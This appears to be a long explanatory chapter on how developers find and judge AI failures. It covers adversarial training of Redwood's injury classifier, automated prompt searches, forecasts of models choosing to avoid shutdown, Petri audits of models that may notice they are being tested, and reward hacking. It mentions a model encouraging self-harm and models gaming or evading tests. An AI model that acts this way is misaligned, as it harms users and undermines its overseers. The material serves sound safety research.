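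Researchers searched two existing datasets for people who had rated the same or similar material more than once. In PRISM, where people rate replies from language models, one person gave the same friendly reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers examined 44 cases in which someone's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. They classed 57% as non-attitudes and 32% as preferences constructed on the spot. For example, someone rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 one time and 54 another, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. These percentages describe only the inconsistent ratings, and the classification depends on the researchers' judgment.

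In the other dataset, PluriHarms, people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. Ghafouri and colleagues treat this as a preference that depended on the wording. It seems at least as likely that the person had a firm view about reactor accidents but didn't understand the second prompt. Better instructions or an expert could correct a misunderstanding, but they couldn't reveal a preference the person didn't have.

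Inconsistent answers are a more serious problem when they shift the average than when they scatter evenly around it. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings about 13 points lower than the more consistent half, and removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. Part of this pattern may come from the scale, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The result doesn't show which raters were right, and PluriHarms leaves open whether removing or discounting the inconsistent ones would produce a better reward model.

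The inconsistencies remained among people who passed attention checks, and they varied with the wording and type of content. Both findings are evidence against the simpler explanation that people weren't paying attention. Background and political views explained almost none of the differences in consistency, so a developer can't avoid the problem by recruiting evaluators from a particular group.

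Asking some questions twice is an inexpensive way to find unstable answers, but it won't reveal mistakes that people make consistently. Someone who takes "helpful" to mean comforting when the developer means informative will give the same answer each time. Evaluators who thought the robot hand was grasping the object would probably have approved the clip again. To find those errors, a developer needs some questions whose answers it can check against an independent source, such as the official tests in the programming task or a second camera beside the robot's hand.

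## Searching on purpose for cases that fail

An independent check, such as a second camera, reveals a failure only if the system fails during a test, and randomly chosen tests will probably miss a rare failure. A developer can instead search for failures on purpose. A person or program proposes a case, the system responds, and someone judges whether the response was a failure. The judgment guides the next proposal, so later cases become more likely to fail. The developer can also train the system on the failures and then search again. Researchers call cases found this way adversarial examples. ReQueST's search for clips with a high predicted reward worked on the same principle.

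Mistakes by the evaluator matter more here than in a random test, because they steer the search. If an evaluator takes harmless behavior for a failure, the search will produce more of it. If they overlook a real failure, the search will move on to other cases, and the system will never train on it.

### Random and adversarial tests of agents

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018), an early comparison of random and adversarial testing, avoided this problem by using a simulator to detect failures. It tested two kinds of agent. One drove a car around randomly generated tracks and failed if it hit a wall. The other controlled a humanoid body that started in a random standing pose, and failed if the body fell over.

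The random test drew tracks or poses until the agent failed. The adversarial test used a neural network to predict how likely the agent was to fail on a given track or from a given pose. The test drew a batch of tracks or poses, ran the agent on the one with the highest predicted chance of failure, and repeated this with new batches until the agent failed.

Training the predictor was difficult because the finished agents rarely failed. A typical humanoid agent fell once in 110,000 attempts, and its training had taken only about 300,000 attempts. Uesato and colleagues therefore trained the predictor on records of earlier versions of the same agent, which failed more often. This works only if the finished agent still fails in similar situations.

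The table gives the median results for five agents of each kind. The times for the adversarial test include training the predictor.

| | Random test | Adversarial test |
|---|---|---|
| Driving: attempts to find a failure | 1,000 | 5 |
| Driving: time | 2.7 hours | 6 minutes |
| Humanoid: attempts to find a failure | 110,000 | 33 |
| Humanoid: time | 77 hours | 76 minutes |

A developer who ran as many random tests as the humanoid had attempts in training would still have had about a 7% chance of seeing no failures. The researchers also repeated the situations in which the agent had failed during training. This often found failures faster than random testing, but one humanoid agent had learned to handle all of those situations and still fell in others.

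An adversarial test makes failures look more common than they are, so a developer who wants to know the true rate has to correct for the search:

estimated failure rate = average of [p(x)/q(x) × failure(x)]

Here p(x) is how often situation x normally occurs, q(x) is how often the search picks it, and failure(x) is 1 if the agent fails and 0 if it doesn't. If the search picks tracks with tight double bends 200 times as often as they normally occur, each crash on such a track counts as 1/200 of a crash. Estimating the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three, with 95% reliability, took 15,000 attempts with this method and 510,000 with random testing. But if the predictor wrongly rates a dangerous situation as safe, a short test will probably leave it out and the estimate will be too low.

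Uesato and colleagues drew every track and pose from the training distribution, so each failure they found could happen to the agent in normal use. They point out that if a search can generate any case, people generally have to decide what counts as a failure.

### Injuries that a classifier missed

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at the nonprofit Redwood Research relied on people for that decision in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022). Their system read three sentences of a story and added a fourth. A language model suggested sentences, and a classifier rejected any in which someone seemed to get hurt. The researchers used this system as a stand-in for ones in which a single failure could be catastrophic, so they wanted the classifier to miss as few injuries as possible.

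The labelers had a fairly precise rule. A sentence counted as injurious if, on the most natural reading, it introduced a new injury to a living person or animal, or revealed that a known injury was worse than the story had suggested. The injury had to begin by the end of the sentence and be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut. Illness and death also counted.

Labelers could answer "Yes", "No" or "Unsure", and the researchers trained the classifier to treat "Unsure" as an injury. This is more cautious than the rule in the apple experiment by Rahtz and colleagues, where contractors gave an unreadable clip the same score as a blank wall.

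After training a first classifier on ordinary passages, the researchers paid contractors to write passages that contained an injury but that the classifier rated as safe. They used a language model to paraphrase these passages, and later gave contractors an editing tool that suggested changes. They added the results to the training data. The table compares the first classifier with the final one.

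| | First classifier | Final classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Time for a contractor to find a failure, with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Time for a contractor to find a failure, without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Injuries missed in ordinary passages | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Harmless ordinary passages rejected | 25.5% | 24.5% |

Failures became about twice as hard to find, and the classifier did no worse on ordinary text. But with only two misses before and two after, even a large improvement on ordinary text could have gone unnoticed. The final classifier's two misses were also debatable. In one, a character tells another that he didn't look so good the last time they met, which could mean that he had been hurt, ill or drunk.

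### Searching for failures finds borderline cases

Two people labeling the same passage disagreed 0.39% of the time on ordinary passages and 10.2% on adversarial ones. This is partly because the contractors were told to lower the classifier's score as far as they could while keeping the passage injurious, and the easiest way was often to make the injury less definite.

The researchers looked at ten of the passages that got past the final classifier and picked out the most serious. In it, a woman who has just died is in the afterlife with her mother, and in the last sentence she sees her father smiling at her. Her father must have died too, so this arguably counts under the rule, but many readers would say that nobody gets hurt in that sentence.

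Because of a misunderstanding with the company that supplied the labelers, the test sets had no "Unsure" option. Labelers had to answer "Yes" or "No" even for passages like this one, and they answered "Yes" to many of them. The times in the table therefore partly measure how long it takes to find an arguable injury, and clear injuries may have taken longer to find.

Even when labelers rarely make mistakes, their mistakes can outnumber the failures they are looking for. If two labelers each make independent mistakes on 0.2% of passages, they will disagree on about 0.4%, roughly the disagreement rate for ordinary text. The ordinary test had about 97,600 harmless passages, so one such labeler would wrongly mark about 195 of them as injurious. The classifier accepts three-quarters of harmless passages, so nearly 150 of the 195 would look like missed injuries, compared with two real ones. Ziegler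 and colleagues had two people label each passage and sent disagreements to a third, more trusted person. If mistakes are independent, the first two labelers would both be wrong about fewer than one harmless passage in the whole test. A second labeler doesn't help if both misunderstand the rule in the same way.

Clear failures remained too. Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, published a few months later, reports that one of the team's researchers took only about 40 minutes to write a passage in which a man unmistakably dies but which the classifier rated 99.9% likely to be harmless. The team concluded that training had neither reduced failures on random text nor removed the worst failures, and said its first announcement had been too positive.

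Redwood Research suggested rewarding contractors for finding the most serious injuries instead of the lowest scores, and retraining the classifier much more often. The first change would probably have helped the labelers too, because people agree more easily about an explicit death than an implied one. The team also suspected that the classifier had partly learned to recognize the style of the contractors' passages, as the verifier in the prover-verifier games seems to have done. The classifier was small even for 2022 and couldn't fully learn the adversarial examples, so a larger model might have gained more from the same training.

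### Searching with ordinary-looking prompts

Language models can now propose the cases themselves, and they can try far more than a team of contractors could. Left alone, such a search may settle on gibberish that happens to set off the behavior. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, trained models to search for prompts and used a fluency term to keep the prompts natural. In the Bayesian form that inspired their method, the score of a prompt is

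log P(response | prompt) + log P(prompt)

The first term is higher if the prompt makes the response more likely, and the second is higher if the prompt reads like ordinary text. ReQueST adds a trajectory's log-probability to its objective for much the same reason.

Rare behaviors are also hard to find. Suppose a model gives a harmful reply once in 100,000 times after one prompt and once in 10,000 times after another. A search that samples 100 replies to each will probably find no harmful ones, so it won't show that the second prompt is more promising. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, worked on this problem in 2025. According to its summary on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page, it trained agents to write realistic prompts that bring out specified behaviors in several families of open-weight models, and guided the agents with a lower bound on how often a behavior occurs.

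In her talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, Schwettmann, a co-founder of Transluce, explains that the bound relies on a separate proposal model. When the proposal model writes a harmful reply, the developer can calculate how likely the tested model is to write exactly that reply after each prompt, even if it never does so in 100 tries. This gives the second prompt a higher score. The result is a lower bound because the tested model could also write harmful replies that the proposal model didn't write. In one case Schwettmann describes, the search produced a message from an anxious and depressed user asking what to do, and the tested model encouraged the user to self-harm. A real user could easily send such a message, and anyone can see that the reply is dangerous.

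Transluce has since used automated searches to build *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026), a public catalog of behaviors that a single message can bring out in six open-weight models. It groups more than 175,000 transcripts into over 1,300 patterns. For example, one model replied in Russian to an English question about an overcrowded lifeboat. Some behaviors occur in about 1% of replies to a given prompt, and others occur almost every time.

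People couldn't read that many transcripts, so another language model judged them against a rubric, a list of yes-or-no questions that defines the behavior. *Toward a public science of model behavior* explains that tests of ability often have a correct answer, but a test of behavior needs someone to define what counts. A search can exploit a loose definition. For example, an early rubric for self-harm counted advice to put ice on the skin, and the search found such advice. The researchers reviewed the search's transcripts, had a language model revise the rubric wherever the judge disagreed with them, and repeated this until the judge consistently agreed with them.

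This procedure is good at removing false alarms, because when the search exploits a gap in the rubric, a reviewer sees the resulting mistakes. It is less likely to reveal failures that the rubric doesn't count, because the search isn't rewarded for finding them and so few will reach the reviewer.

### Forecasting how often failures will occur

As Schwettmann points out, a search can find situations in which a model misbehaves but may not show how likely those situations are in real use. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead used a modest random sample of queries to estimate what would happen with many more.

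For each query, they measured the probability that the model would show the behavior, even if it didn't do so in the test. They found that the highest of these probabilities rises in a regular way as the number of queries grows. If Q(n) is the probability that only one query in n exceeds, then approximately

−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

where the method fits C and k to the ten highest probabilities in the sample. Suppose that one query in 100 has at least a 0.01% chance of producing some harmful action, and one in 1,000 has at least a 0.1% chance. Between these two points, −ln Q falls from 9.2 to 6.9, or by a quarter. If it falls by another quarter with each further tenfold increase, one query in 10,000 will have at least a 0.56% chance and one in 100,000 at least a 2.1% chance.

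In one set of tests, the researchers generated 100,000 system prompts, the instructions that a developer gives a model before a user's first message. The prompts were for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. They then asked a model multiple-choice questions that included a bad option, such as avoiding being shut down. From samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the highest probability that the model would choose the bad option under any of up to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for a simpler statistical method.

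Developers most need a forecast when no prompt in the sample makes the bad choice more likely than not. In those cases, the method's average error rose to 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the simpler method. When the researchers forecast the share of prompts that would lead to a bad choice, their method was typically off by a factor of about 11, and the simpler one by a factor of more than 10,000.

An error of that size could still change a decision about releasing a model, but the forecasts are much better than assuming that a behavior never happens because nobody has seen it. The forecasts depend on future queries resembling the sample. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when people use a model in new ways, and they warn that answers to multiple-choice questions may not match behavior in open-ended tasks.

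The multiple-choice format also made every failure easy to recognize. If evaluators recognized only a fifth of failures for every query, all the measured probabilities would be a fifth of their true values and the forecast would be too low. If they recognized none, the method would have nothing to extrapolate from.

### Realism in Petri audits

Realism also matters because a capable language model may notice that it is being tested and behave better than it would in real use. This is a particular concern with Petri, an auditing tool released by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In a Petri audit, one model plays the user and simulates the surroundings of the model under test, often over many turns. Anthropic used automated auditing agents in its assessments of Claude 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK AI Security Institute built tests of Sonnet 4.5 with an early version of Petri.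 In 2026, Anthropic was still using Petri to look for harmful behavior by agents in a wide range of simulated workplaces.

In Petri 2.0, released in January 2026, Anthropic added a classifier that checks the auditor's behavior for realism at every turn, and rewrote some of the auditor's starting instructions. It expected these changes to make models less likely to realize, without saying so, that they were being tested, but had no concrete evidence of how large the effect was. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the realism filter is off by default in the current version. When a developer turns it on, the default minimum score is 0.6.

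A developer can also make audits more realistic without filtering anything out. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) supplied the auditor with system prompts, tool definitions and code from real deployments. They were testing for reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task as intended. Their measure of realism, based on how easily transcripts can be told apart from real ones, rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The rate of reward hacking didn't change significantly, which suggests that, in this case at least, the failures weren't simply a product of the artificial setting.

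More realistic prompts alone may not make an audit realistic. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* describes audits for sycophancy in which a model trained to write like real users helped the auditor. Individual messages became more realistic, but whole audits did not. The researchers found evidence that the audits remained unrealistic because the conversations were unnaturally structured and the scenarios were harmful.

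If harmful scenarios look unrealistic because they are harmful, a strict realism filter will tend to remove the scenarios the audit is meant to find. A developer can check for this by comparing how serious the rejected and accepted scenarios are.

### Strange inputs and hidden results

There are still good reasons to prefer natural cases. *What can be learned from scary demos?* describes a test scenario that had led a language model to report wrongdoing on its own initiative. Small changes that made the setup less odd, such as combining two of the model's tools into one, stopped the behavior. The model ran without its usual reasoning in this test, so the result may not hold in general. But a failure that depends on such an unlikely combination of details is weak evidence about what the model will do in ordinary use, and a developer who spends weeks on it may neglect a more common failure.

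Unlikely inputs still occur when a system is widely used. If a model receives a billion queries a day, a kind of message that makes up one in 10 million will arrive about 100 times a day, even though a person reading one might well call it unrealistic. Anthropic has proposed a compromise called abstractive red-teaming, which searches for categories of query instead of exact wordings. Each category covers many messages that people might send, so a failure is less likely to depend on one peculiar phrase. But a search that favors common categories could still miss a rare situation in which a mistake would be very harmful.

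Naturalness is also a poor guide to whether people can judge a case, because it describes the input, while people have to judge the result. The household robot could fail in any of these ways:

| | Result is obvious on video | Result is hard to see on video |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary situation | It drops a plate while clearing the table. | It wipes a cutting board that held raw chicken and puts it away looking clean. |
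| Strange situation | A balloon drifts over the table and it throws a plate at it. | Someone has filled the vinegar bottle with lamp oil, and it cleans the board with that. |

A rule that allows only natural situations would exclude the balloon clip, which anyone could judge, and keep the cutting board, even though nobody could tell from the video that it was unsafe. The injury classifier's failures had the same pattern. The passage in which a man dies was bizarre but easy to label, while the one about the father in the afterlife was hard to label even though it read like an ordinary story.

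A naturalness rule helps evaluators when a case is so strange that they can't make out the result, as with ReQueST's jumbled video frames. The only good reason to leave out the balloon clip is that the situation may be too rare to matter.

The cutting board needs a different remedy, because a search can't find failures that its judge doesn't recognize. Real use sometimes provides clues. OpenAI has used reasoning models to search conversations for subtle signs in users' reactions that something went wrong, including cases where users weren't aware of it. This can reveal failures in ordinary conversations that no tester would have thought to examine. But it works only if the failure affects what the user does next, and an owner who falls ill two days later may never connect the illness with the board. The developer can also swab some of the boards after the robot has cleaned them, use the lab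 results to label those clips correctly, and then search for more like them.

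## Helping people judge harder cases

A developer can't test every cutting board in a laboratory, so for most difficult clips, they can either leave them out or help people judge them. Researchers have tried telling people what to look for, training them, showing them an AI's criticisms or evidence, and measuring how long they take to answer.

### Telling people what to look at

Someone watching a robot carry coffee across a desk has to track several things at once, such as how close the mug gets to a laptop and whether it tilts. Merker and colleagues start from the same problem in teaching robots. A person showing a robot how to carry the mug may steer around the laptop but forget to keep the mug away from people. The robot can detect from such demonstrations which features the person neglected, and a language model identifies features that don't matter for the task, such as the distance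 to an apple.

The robot uses this diagnosis to build what the researchers call an informed prior, a corrected set of starting beliefs about the weights. It keeps what it learned about the carefully taught features, assumes that the irrelevant ones have weights near zero, and discards what it had inferred about the neglected ones. Most of its remaining uncertainty then concerns the neglected features, so the questions with the highest information gain are about them too.

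The robot also tells the person which feature it is unsure about and asks them to focus on it. To interpret the answers, it uses a version of the choice formula that includes attention:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σ βᵢwᵢ(φᵢ(A) − φᵢ(B))))

Here φᵢ is the amount of feature i in a clip, wᵢ is how much the person cares about it, and βᵢ is how much attention they pay to it. If every β is 1, this is the ordinary formula. If a feature's β is 0, the person chooses as though the feature didn't exist.

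Suppose clip A keeps the mug farther from the laptop than clip B does, which adds 3 units of reward for the owner, but tilts the mug more, which subtracts 2. An owner who attends to both features sees a difference of 1 and picks A about 73% of the time. An owner who attends only to the laptop sees a difference of 3 and picks A about 95% of the time. If the robot wrongly assumes that the owner is looking only at the laptop, it will take a choice of B as strong evidence that the laptop doesn't matter.

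Merker and colleagues tested both ideas with 12 people, who judged simulated clips. Each person worked with both the ordinary and the informed prior, with and without the instruction to focus. In each of these four conditions, they answered ten questions about a robot that had neglected the laptop and ten about one that had neglected the person nearby. The informed prior and the instruction each significantly improved the robot's weights. They helped about equally on their own, and most when combined.

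The instruction also made the questions easier to answer and their purpose easier to understand. Average workload fell from about 25 to 17 on a scale from 0 to 100. The informed prior did not affect workload. But participants did not feel significantly better able to express what the robot needed to learn, and they had no clear favorite among the four versions.

This was a favorable test. The researchers told participants the task's four objectives and showed them good examples, so nobody had to work out their own preferences. They also gave the robot a correct diagnosis. In simulation, a robot that mistook a well-taught feature for a neglected one discarded good information and had to relearn it from the answers.

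### How much one feature matters

One participant wasn't sure how much to prioritize the named feature over the others, and another liked balancing the features without guidance. Their complaints point to a limit of this guidance, because someone who looks only at the laptop will usually choose the clip that stays farther from it, whether they care more about the laptop or about spilled coffee.

In simulation, the informed prior on its own beat standard questioning by 13.0% after five questions, and by as much as 30.8% in one case after four. Adding the instruction helped early on when the robot had neglected a single feature, but results then got worse as the robot received more answers. The method limits the total size of the weights, so as the robot became more certain that the laptop mattered, it had to shrink the weights on everything else, and no answer could show that it had shrunk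 them too far. With the ordinary prior, the robot did worse with the instruction than without it.

The user study found the opposite for the ordinary prior. A likely reason is that the simulated person took every feature into account when given no instruction, so an instruction could only remove information. Real people can't watch everything, and an instruction may help them notice something they would have missed. The study stopped after ten questions, so it does not show whether the benefit would last.

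Merker and colleagues suggest asking the person to consider more aspects of the robot's behavior as it learns, but they have not tested this. A household robot might first ask its owner to look only at whether plates crack, then show pairs of clips in which the robot works faster in one but also cracks a plate in it.

### Training people to fit the formula

A developer can also train evaluators beforehand. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, trained people to answer the way a learning algorithm assumes they do. The usual choice formula compares clips by their total reward, called partial return. People may instead judge clips by regret, meaning how far the decisions in the clip fall short of the best possible ones.

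The researchers used a delivery game in which a vehicle loses a point for each move, gains a point for each coin, and gains 50 for reaching its destination. Suppose that in one clip the vehicle collects two coins while driving away from the destination, and in another it drives straight toward the destination but doesn't arrive before the clip ends. The first clip has the higher partial return, but the second shows better decisions.

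Participants first learned the game's rewards. In one experiment with about 40 people per group, displaying each clip's partial return or regret moved people's choices toward the corresponding model. A developer who doesn't yet know the rewards can't display these numbers, so the researchers also taught groups of ten people to work them out, which changed their choices too. Rewording the question had a smaller effect. Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" moved choices significantly toward partial return, but asking which reflected "better decision-making" did not move them significantly toward regret.

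Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they want to change how people express their preferences, not the preferences themselves. Their results suggest that how closely people's answers fit a preference model is a poor measure of whether their judgment has improved. People trained on partial return matched that model more closely, but a system that learned from their answers found near-optimal behavior less often than one that learned from untrained people. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of identifying the right rewards from partial returns alone. People trained on regret in one game did not follow the regret model any more closely in a new game, perhaps because they were tired, yet the rewards learned from their answers improved.

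Training evaluators to apply the same rule can still make their answers easier to interpret, because two people with the same preferences may otherwise apply different rules. But the choice of rule determines what the answers leave out. If the household robot carries knives past a child and nothing happens, an evaluator who has learned to judge immediate outcomes may see nothing wrong with the clip, while one who judges decisions would have a reason to reject it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting both kinds of answer, since winning a lottery is better than losing even if buying the ticket was a bad decision.

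### Critiques written by a model

Unlike an instruction or training, a language model can point out a particular mistake by writing a critique for the evaluator to check. In an early test, described in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked people to find flaws in summaries of long passages. Some worked alone, while others also saw eight critiques from a model. Some summaries contained a flaw that their writer had planted, and these writers later checked what the evaluators had found.

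| | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Model-written summaries in which people found a flaw | 54% | 78% |
| Planted flaws found | 27% | 45% |
| Valid criticisms per summary with a planted flaw | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of criticisms that were valid | 73% | 71% |

People made more criticisms in total, but the share that were valid hardly changed, which implies that unfounded criticisms also rose, from about 0.2 to 0.4 per summary. Most of the extra flaws people found were minor, though some were more serious. Even with help, they missed more than half of the planted flaws. Saunders and colleagues also found signs that models can recognize a poor answer without being able to explain what is wrong with it. An evaluator who reads a list of small complaints might then assume there is nothing worse to find.

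OpenAI later trained a model called CriticGPT to review computer code, as described in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024). Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT so that there were known mistakes to find. CriticGPT caught substantially more of these bugs than human reviewers did, though the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each task. For mistakes that ChatGPT had made itself, people preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

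CriticGPT also reported far more trivial and imaginary problems than people did. Some of this is hard to avoid, because a longer list of complaints is more likely to include both the real bug and a false one. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's draft wrote more complete reviews than contractors working alone. They removed some of its false alarms, but still reported more false problems than the unaided contractors did.

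McAleese and colleagues then ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a first contractor had rated "flawless", most of which was not code. When the critic reported a problem, a second contractor who read the critique agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When contractors rerated "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. This comparison is biased toward the critic, because the 24% covers only answers it flagged, and some contractors may have believed a false criticism. The researchers did not test whether the new ratings would train a better model. They warn that critics could remove some human biases but introduce consistent ones of their own.

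A critique can be as hard to check as the original answer. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) proposes that people judge critiques of critiques, and suggests that this is easier because each step moves from details toward general principles. This would help less if the mistake is in a detail that the later critiques leave out.

The effort of disagreeing also affects what people report. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked labels that an AI had assigned to tables of emissions data. Those who had to supply a correction for every label they rejected corrected fewer labels than the others did. They missed more of the AI's errors but also rejected fewer correct labels, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% instead of 66%). If a missed error is much more harmful than a false alarm, a developer might reasonably choose not to require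 corrections, despite the lower accuracy.

### When the assistant is wrong

An assistant adds little if people simply adopt its answers, because the developer could have used those answers directly. Help is most valuable when the assistant is wrong and the person notices. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study of fact-checking, measured this case separately.

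An AI checked 1,918 sentences from replies by Google's Gemini models and was right 87.7% of the time. The researchers kept its verdict when it was fairly confident and gave the other 280 sentences to people. The AI was right on 60.5% of those and a majority vote of people was right on 71.3%, so dividing the work raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Separate groups then judged the less certain sentences with different kinds of help.

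Showing people only the AI's search results and selected quotations worked best. When the AI's verdict was right, individual accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3%. When it was wrong, the evidence did no measurable harm, with accuracy at 64.0% compared with 61.5% without help. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to at least 84% when the AI was right, but made people significantly less accurate when it was wrong. Presenting arguments for and against an answer made no significant difference in this study, whether the AI was right or wrong, although Palod and colleagues later reported that such arguments helped people.

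Overall accuracy reached 91.3% when people judged the uncertain sentences with the help of evidence. Part of this gain may have come from practice, since some of the raters had taken part in earlier rounds. In a later round, people's accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, and dividing the work between the AI and unassisted people gave 90.3%. By then the evidence no longer helped, and people who saw the AI's full analysis, verdict and confidence were less accurate than people with no help. Jain and colleagues conclude that developers have to keep adapting assistance to their evaluators' skill.

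A broader study, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani et al., 2026), found less benefit. It tested GPT-5-mini and more than 420 people without specialist training on questions about facts, science, long texts and deception. The model was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of the questions. Using people's answers when the model seemed unsure raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

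On the questions where the model was least confident, the researchers showed people its two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's 37.7%. Their accuracy rose 17.4 points where the model was right and 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller gain was not statistically significant. People tended to choose the first suggestion, even when the second was correct.

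Xu and colleagues also had the model split each question into smaller ones and pass the uncertain parts to people. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long texts but fell by 41.7 points on graduate-level science questions. These figures are imprecise because the whole test had only 122 questions. Results did not improve on the deception tasks because the smaller questions, though easier to judge than the original, left out the one that mattered. For a conversation about gardening, for example, the model sent people questions about the gardening advice but none about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously.

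The model's confidence was also useless for detecting its mistakes on those tasks. People did slightly better than the model on one of the deception datasets, so their judgments could have helped, but the developer could not have used the model's confidence to decide when to ask them.

### What response times add

A learner can also get more information from each answer without changing what the evaluator sees. People usually decide faster when they have a strong preference, so *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) uses response time to estimate how strong a preference is.

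The method borrows a model from psychology in which evidence for one option or the other builds up, with random fluctuations, until it reaches a threshold and the person chooses. If we count a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1, the model implies that

(reward of A − reward of B) / threshold = average choice / average decision time

The decision time excludes the time a person needs to take in the question. With a threshold of 0.5, the model gives the same choice probabilities as the usual formula, and the following decision times.

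| Difference in reward | Chance of picking the better clip | Average decision time, compared with a tie |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 55% | 99.7% |
| 3 | 95% | 60% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 33% |

A few answers could hardly distinguish a difference of 3 from one of 6, because the person nearly always makes the same choice in both cases. But the decision takes about half as long when the difference is 6. For near ties, decision time is almost constant and adds very little to what the answers show.

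The researchers built simulated people from three datasets of real choices and response times. A system that used both choices and times identified a person's favorite option more reliably than one that used choices alone. It also did better than a system that deliberately asked about near ties, which take longer to answer. Response times can therefore reduce the need to ask about near ties by providing more information from easy questions, though they don't make hard questions easier. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) extends the idea to more general reward models.

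People can be slow to answer for many reasons, such as reading a long reply or stopping to answer the phone. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares response times only within similar groups, such as answers from the same person. In artificial tasks with simulated times, its method matched the standard one with 61% to 83% as much data. *Beyond Labels* (2026) asked people to rank or select from sets of items. After accounting for set size, the researchers found no further difference in response time between questions from early in learning and later ones, which they had expected to be harder.

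A quick, confident answer can also be wrong. The owner who can't see the cracked plate behind the bowls will probably choose the faster clip without hesitating. A robot that uses response times would then infer a strong preference for that clip, so using the response time would make the error worse.

### What each method asks of people

The methods differ in how much work they give evaluators and in which mistakes they leave uncorrected.

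| Method | What the evaluator has to do | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Naming a feature | Watch one feature and set the others aside | Wrong tradeoffs, and problems with features the robot didn't name |
| Training people to follow a choice model | Learn a rule and apply it to every clip | Harms or risks the rule ignores |
| Model-written critiques | Check each reported problem and look for others | False alarms people accept, and flaws that neither they nor the model notice |
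| Evidence without a verdict | Read the evidence and reach a conclusion | Mistakes caused by missing or misleading evidence |
| Response times | Answer attentively, without interruptions | Quick mistakes that look like strong preferences |

If the crack is visible at the edge of the picture, the robot can help by asking its owner to watch the plates. A critic that notices the crack can help even if the robot didn't know that plates mattered. If the crack is out of view, a critic with access to the robot's sensors could still report it, but without a second camera the owner would have to trust the critic's report.

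Before relying on any assistance, a developer can test it by planting known faults in some clips, as McAleese and colleagues did with code, and giving evaluators wrong advice about some of the others. The developer should then report accuracy separately for right and wrong advice. If the advice is right 90% of the time, people who accept all of it will score 90% overall but miss every fault the assistant missed.
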